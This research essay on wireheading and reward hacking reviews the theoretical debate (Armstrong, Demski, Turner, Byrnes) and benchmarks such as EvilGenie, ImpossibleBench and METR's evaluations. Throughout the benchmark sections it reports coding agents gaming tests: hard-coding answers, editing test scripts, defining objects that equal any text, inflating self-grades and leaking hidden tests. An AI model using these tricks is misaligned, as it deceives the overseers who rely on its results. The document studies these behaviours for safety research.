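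The designer must settle in advance what counts as evidence about the goal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "asking" and "parent" would need definitions, and that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing the agent from influencing its goal doesn't ensure that it learns the right one. If the designer's sealed envelope contained the instruction "maximize the barometer readings", the weather AI couldn't influence its goal but would still build the domes.

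### Teaching the agent the difference

Armstrong's essay on the goal-relativity of wireheading also suggests three ways to teach an agent which methods of raising its reward are legitimate. The first is to build the intended reward rule into the agent, which is possible only if the designer can write the whole rule.

Second, the agent could treat the rewards from training as information and try to model the rule behind them. It might even take the box apart to see how it works. The designer would have to give it suitable initial assumptions, so that if it found a wire that split in two, it would interpret the split as part of the intended calculation, as she does.

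The third method is to provide examples where the signal doesn't match the goal. The designer could unplug the box for a while and give the agent the correct rewards by hand. She could also tell it to expect some noise, so that it doesn't treat every quirk of the box as part of the rule. She needs to know the correct rewards only for these examples.

Since the weather AI could still reset its barometers, Armstrong proposes extending the methods outwards, for example by teaching the agent what counts as a human or a coffee cup and letting it ask about difficult cases. He expects people to answer such questions more reliably than questions about their values. Most of us can say whether someone has spilled the coffee, even in an unfamiliar situation.

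### Does a trained agent want reward?

Many of these designs are meant to remove an incentive to seek reward, but researchers disagree about whether ordinary training creates that incentive. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, divides the problem in two. In the *easy problem of wireheading*, the designer already has a program that evaluates outcomes. Current-reward-function optimization solves it because the agent judges possible futures by the current program.

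The *hard problem* arises when no such program exists, for instance when the agent must satisfy a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. It may then manipulate her to make her easier to satisfy. Demski thinks that making the agent uncertain about its utility function doesn't obviously solve this, because nobody knows how to set up the uncertainty correctly. He divides the delusion box problem in the same way. An agent whose model shows that the box produces illusions won't value them, but no agent will have a perfect model of the real world.

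Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that both problems rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to it, and a trained agent does not try to maximize it. Designers should therefore ask which sequence of rewards would produce the values they want. For example, an agent might come to care about making diamonds before it knew anything about its training. By the time it learned how its rewards arose, its existing values might leave it little opportunity to develop an interest in reward.

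Demski agreed that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes an agent seek reward, but worried that training can't correct an agent that does seek it because, as with Cohen's proximal model, no reward can count as evidence against a model that correctly predicts where reward comes from. He also tentatively doubted that the order of training matters as much as Turner suggested. Turner replied that rewards don't train an agent to predict them. He added that an agent that cared about diamonds could switch off its own learning, after which no later reward would change it.

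Steven Byrnes takes a position between these two in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He considers agents that learn a model of the world and, separately, learn how desirable each thing in it is. When a reward is higher or lower than the agent expected, a simple updating process adjusts how desirable the agent finds whatever it was thinking about. The agent makes plans to get what it finds desirable, which need not be reward. Byrnes cites Armstrong and colleagues as experts who sometimes write as if what the agent wants were reward.

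An agent could still acquire some desire for reward. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak* drive, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a *strong* one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks the weak kind is more likely, partly because of the order in which an agent learns. A child discovers that eating sweets feels good long before learning that certain signals in the brain predict the same feeling. By then the child already predicts the reward from the sweets, so the reward is no longer a surprise that could make the signals desirable.

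For extra protection, Byrnes suggests finding the concept of "the reward signal itself" inside an agent's model and fixing its desirability at neutral. A definition of wireheading would be directly useful here, because someone would have to decide which concepts to treat this way. For example, an agent with no interest in its reward counter might still care about barometer readings. The designer would also need tools for interpreting the model, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build them.

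In a 2025 discussion, Byrnes gave the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on a wall. He expects it to want the button pressed, and to take control of the button if it can. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it, even if it understands how the wire works. If it did so once, the reward would change its desires so that it wanted to do it again, but it decides whether to try the first time based on the desires it already has. Similarly, a person can understand an addictive drug without wanting to take it.

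Another participant thought this depended on a delicate balance. A very simple agent might be satisfied with videos of the button, a more capable one would care about the real button, and one slightly more capable than that might focus on the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in the videos because they bring no reward. He also said that neither he nor anyone else has a plan for a reward function that would reliably keep a superintelligent agent from trying to kill its programmers and users.

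Byrnes classifies taking control of the button as specification gaming. But if the button was meant to record a person's approval, Armstrong would call this wireheading, because the agent has taken over the measurement. So even if Byrnes is right that the agent will not use the wire, it may still seize the button or deceive the person who presses it.

Turner's approach also leaves designers to choose which behaviour to reward. They might give an agent chances to rewire its reward circuit and reward it only when it doesn't. Demski pointed out that this training would still allow the agent to manipulate people, and that designers are more likely to notice the gap if they first try to specify what they are teaching. A definition that covered deceiving a tester as well as rewiring the circuit would show them that they needed examples of both.

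## How formal rules compare with human judgement in tests of AI systems

Coding tasks make it fairly easy to compare mechanical rules with human judgement. The agent's reward depends on whether its program passes a set of tests, so the measurement channel consists largely of files, and a computer can check whether the agent has changed them. People can then read the same work and decide whether the agent cheated.

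### Three detectors and human review

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared formal rules with human judgement in *EvilGenie*, using 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection. They tested three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, its own solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and it could edit all four.

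The researchers used three detectors. The first flags any change to the test files, including deletion. The second uses *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, and flags a program that passes all the visible tests but fails a held-out one. The third is a language model that reads the problem and the submitted program, then classifies the program as a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

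People reviewed the flagged cases and counted them as reward hacking if an agent wrote the answers to particular tests into its program or altered the tests. They did not count heuristics, such as a program that searches properly when the input is small and always answers 0 when it is large. Excluding heuristics matters because they made up about 21 per cent of Claude Code's submissions on the clear problems, while hard-coded answers made up only 2 per cent.

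The paper's tables imply 14 confirmed reward hacks in 462 submissions. Nine of the 14 were on just nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement.

| Detector | What it needs in advance | Hacks caught | Hacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to test files | A list of files to watch | 1 | 13 | 5 or 6 |
| Held-out tests | Correct answers to further cases | 7 | 7 | 4, plus 3 heuristics |
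| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude Code only) | The problem and a description of typical hacks | 9 | 2 | 3 |

The paper reports 12 real cases for the judges to find, but its other figures imply 11. The miss counts are minimums, because the reviewers only spot-checked submissions that no detector had flagged.

The check on test files is closest to a syntactic rule. It compares files before and after the agent's work, and its result doesn't depend on what the designer wanted. All its false alarms came from Gemini CLI, which sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues report six such cases in one place and five in another. They think the agent had learned to clean up after itself, and they call the deletions undesirable but not reward hacking, because deleting the script didn't help the agent pass.

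The 13 misses matter less if the check only needs to detect wireheading. In all of them, the agent wrote answers into its program and left the tests alone, which is closer to specification gaming. The one hack that the check caught may not be wireheading either. Gemini CLI edited the test script after a first attempt to run it failed, and its edits removed the time limit. But its program was correct and also passed the original script, so it gained nothing from the edits. If wireheading requires a higher reward than the agent would have received through an intact channel, this wasn't wireheading, and all of the check's alarms were false.

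Held-out tests made different errors. They flagged honest programs that failed a single held-out test because they were too slow or overlooked an unusual input. They missed agents that hard-coded a few answers but still failed the visible tests. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the test cases weren't varied enough.

On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed no known hack and raised one false alarm. Most of its other errors are debatable. In two false alarms, the program calculated the right answer and then copied the number of decimal places each test expected. Both misses involved a problem whose faulty test required a 0 where the problem asked for positive integers. The reviewers counted adding special code to satisfy that test as hacking. GPT-5 couldn't see the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake.

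Gabor and colleagues add that it could be harmless or even desirable for an agent to correct an ambiguous problem's test file so that it accepts every right answer. The check on test files would still flag the change, just as a rule based on where the agent intervenes flags the repair of a stuck barometer.

### Failed attempts and harder cases

A rule also has to specify whether an unsuccessful attempt counts as wireheading. If an agent deletes one failing test but another test still fails, its reward doesn't rise. A definition that compares rewards would therefore exclude the deletion, although a designer would probably want to know about it.

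In *HACKTRACE* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues show how much the choice of label affects a detector. They collected 173,561 records of a small language model solving programming problems and labelled them in two ways. One label marks any shortcut visible in the final files, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. The other also requires that the program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

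On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained on successful shortcuts scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at distinguishing attempted shortcuts from honest work (guessing scores 0.5). Detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.96 and nearly 1. In a blind audit of 305 records, human reviewers helped by a language model agreed with the final labels 97 per cent of the time. So people and automatic labels can agree closely, at least on short programs and when someone has already listed what counts as a shortcut.

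Agreement can be lower when the task requires more judgement. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two language-model judges agreed with each other on 93.6 per cent of runs, but each matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. The paper treats this sample as a check on disagreements, not as an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. On one kind of task, the judges disagreed more often because they had different thresholds for treating a result as noise.

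### Tasks in which success proves cheating

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by building tasks that an honest agent cannot complete. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, it might change a test's expected result from 4 to 5, or keep the original test and add a second one that expects 5. The agents' instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so the rule is simply that any program that passes has cheated.

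ImpossibleBench includes two versions each of 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software. One version has a single altered answer in its tests, and the other has tests that contradict each other. The benchmark includes SWE-bench tasks only if both the known correct repair and an empty repair failed the altered tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer.

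These tasks also provide known cases for testing judges. Language-model judges detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a judge missed, the agent was supposed to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names. The altered test required the program to give priority to an outdated name. The agent complied, and the judge accepted its explanation that this kept the program compatible with older versions.

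The rule works because Zhong and colleagues had decided that the specification was right and the tests were wrong. If a company's specification were out of date and the company wanted its software to do whatever the tests require, the same program would be a success. The rule ignores this difference in goals, so it passes the same-verdict test, but its verdict is correct only for the goal the researchers chose.

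The instructions in the experiments differed enough to come close to changing the agents' goal. One set told agents to follow the specification "and pass all tests", while the strictest told them to stop and report a faulty test. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under the loosest instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest. The rule counted a pass as cheating in both cases, although an agent told to pass all tests could reasonably have been unsure what its user wanted.

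Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, keep the tasks solvable and plant ways to cheat. They gave language models 21 text games, along with a simulated file system. The designer writes a list of hacks 𝓗 in advance. Each hack *h* in the list is a function of what the agent observes and does, with

*h*(*o*, *a*) = 1

if action *a* after observation *o* triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. The program that runs the game can therefore flag every planted hack without a judge.

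| Planted hack | What triggers the flag | Average rate for 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game | Exploiting a planted error in the code | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions | Reading them | 17.5% |
| Opponent's instructions | Adding text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

The rate is the share of three-game runs in which the agent triggered the hack at least once. Most of these hacks are not wireheading in the narrow sense. Reading an answer, for example, leaves the scoring unchanged.

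Once the list is fixed, the function *h* can be computed without information about goals. But the designers wrote the list with a goal in mind, much as a designer writes down the conditions under which she trusts her reward. They count reading the solution file as a hack because they want the agent to work out the answer. The instructions for the word game Wordle don't forbid reading other files, and a designer testing how well agents search a file system would count the same action as a success.

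Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a flag doesn't always show whether an agent meant to cheat. The agent may open a file out of curiosity. One planted bug lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a weak player might do by mistake. They argue that many of the hacks were deliberate, because a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, and because some models recognized the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them.

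### Labelled tampering in reinforcement learning

In other experiments, researchers build the tampering action themselves, so they know exactly when the agent uses it. Africa and Ting did this by letting a language model grade its own answers. They found that manipulation earns more reward than honest work if manipulation always yields 1 and honest work yields at most *r* < 1 per step. This result follows from a short calculation.

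Let *γ* be the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. An agent that always manipulates receives

1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*).

If it works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it receives at most

*r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

Always manipulating is worth at least 1 − *r* more than taking one honest step and then manipulating. With *γ* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, for example, the first is worth 10 and the second is worth at most 9.8.

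Grade inflation was much smaller for judging whether film reviews were positive, a clearer task than summarising news. When the grade determined the reward, the average grade on film reviews exceeded accuracy by about 0.20, less than a quarter of the figure for summaries. When the grade had no effect on the reward, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was near zero or negative. Inflating grades also didn't always replace doing the task, since one of the two models, Mistral-7B, still got about 75 per cent of arithmetic questions right while inflating its grades.

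This last result shows that the paper's own criterion is hard to apply. Under that criterion, a task-focused action affects the observation only through the resulting state. Here the observation is the grade, which the model sets directly whether or not it grades honestly, so on a strict reading even honest grading is not task-focused. A grade of 1 is inflated only if the answer is wrong, so Africa and Ting had to mark the answers independently to measure the inflation.

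Manipulation in that experiment is the best way to earn reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a case where it isn't. A simulated agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors, which grow over time and shrink when it does these things. Let *D*ₜ be the sum of the squares of the three needs at step *t*. Besides a reward for completing the task, the agent receives *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁ at each step. Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel and these extra rewards add up to

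*D*₀ − *D*_T.

Each need starts at 0.5, so *D*₀ = 0.75 and the agent can gain at most 0.75 in reward by relieving its needs. Metoyer also gave some agents an action that sets all three needs to zero. Because the reward from this action is capped, it shouldn't draw an agent away from the task. An agent that finishes in 17 of a possible 640 steps receives about 0.98 from the task alone.

A standard learning method nevertheless failed in most cases where the tampering action was available:

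| Environment | Runs solved without the tampering action | Runs solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first environment and found that an agent could always earn a discounted return of at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and completing the task. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. In one configuration, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the tampering action restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 led to only 3 successes.

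The agents were hard to classify even with the action labelled. Under the study's rule, an agent was a "tamperer" if it used the action at least once per episode, and all 80 agents in the first environment met that standard. But an agent that acted at random for 640 steps would use the action about 91 times. When the needs grew slowly, the trained agents used it on about 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected by chance. Metoyer therefore thinks it is safer to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper. The rule would also count the best policy as tampering, even though it completes the task. The study used small environments and one learning method, and its proposed explanation for the failure has not been tested.

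### How much a classification can change

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended heavily on how evaluators counted cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up.

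| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

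METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". This definition depends on what the designers expected. In one of METR's examples, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Neither obviously changes how the scoring works, so a rule that detected only interference with the scoring might count both as successes and raise the estimate of the model's ability. A narrow definition of wireheading could therefore be correct but unsuitable for deciding which results to count.

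### Finding the measurement channel

In these experiments, people had already identified the measurement channel or decided what would count as cheating. Gabor and colleagues named the test files, Roth and colleagues planted the hacks, and Metoyer built the tampering action. The measurement tampering benchmarks described earlier also label the measurements for the detector. A syntactic definition would have to identify the channel without such labels, and good results with labels don't show whether it could. The most direct test of such a definition would change only what the designer wanted and keep everything else fixed, but none of these experiments did that.

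One of the cheating methods in *ImpossibleBench* shows why finding the channel is difficult. In a task from the web framework Django, contradictory tests required one value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 put the value inside a new kind of object that counts as equal to any text. It left the test files alone, but when the tests compared the value with the expected text, the computer ran GPT-5's code, so GPT-5 controlled the comparison from within the program it was supposed to write.

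A rule that covers only changes to the test files would miss this. We could extend the rule to any code that affects how the tests compare values, but it would then flag many ordinary programs. A program that handles fractions, for example, may define its own comparison so that 1/2 equals 2/4. In both cases the tests run the agent's code and the causal diagram has the same arrows, so we again have to decide where the channel begins. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart because she knows that 1/2 and 2/4 should be equal and that two different error codes should not.
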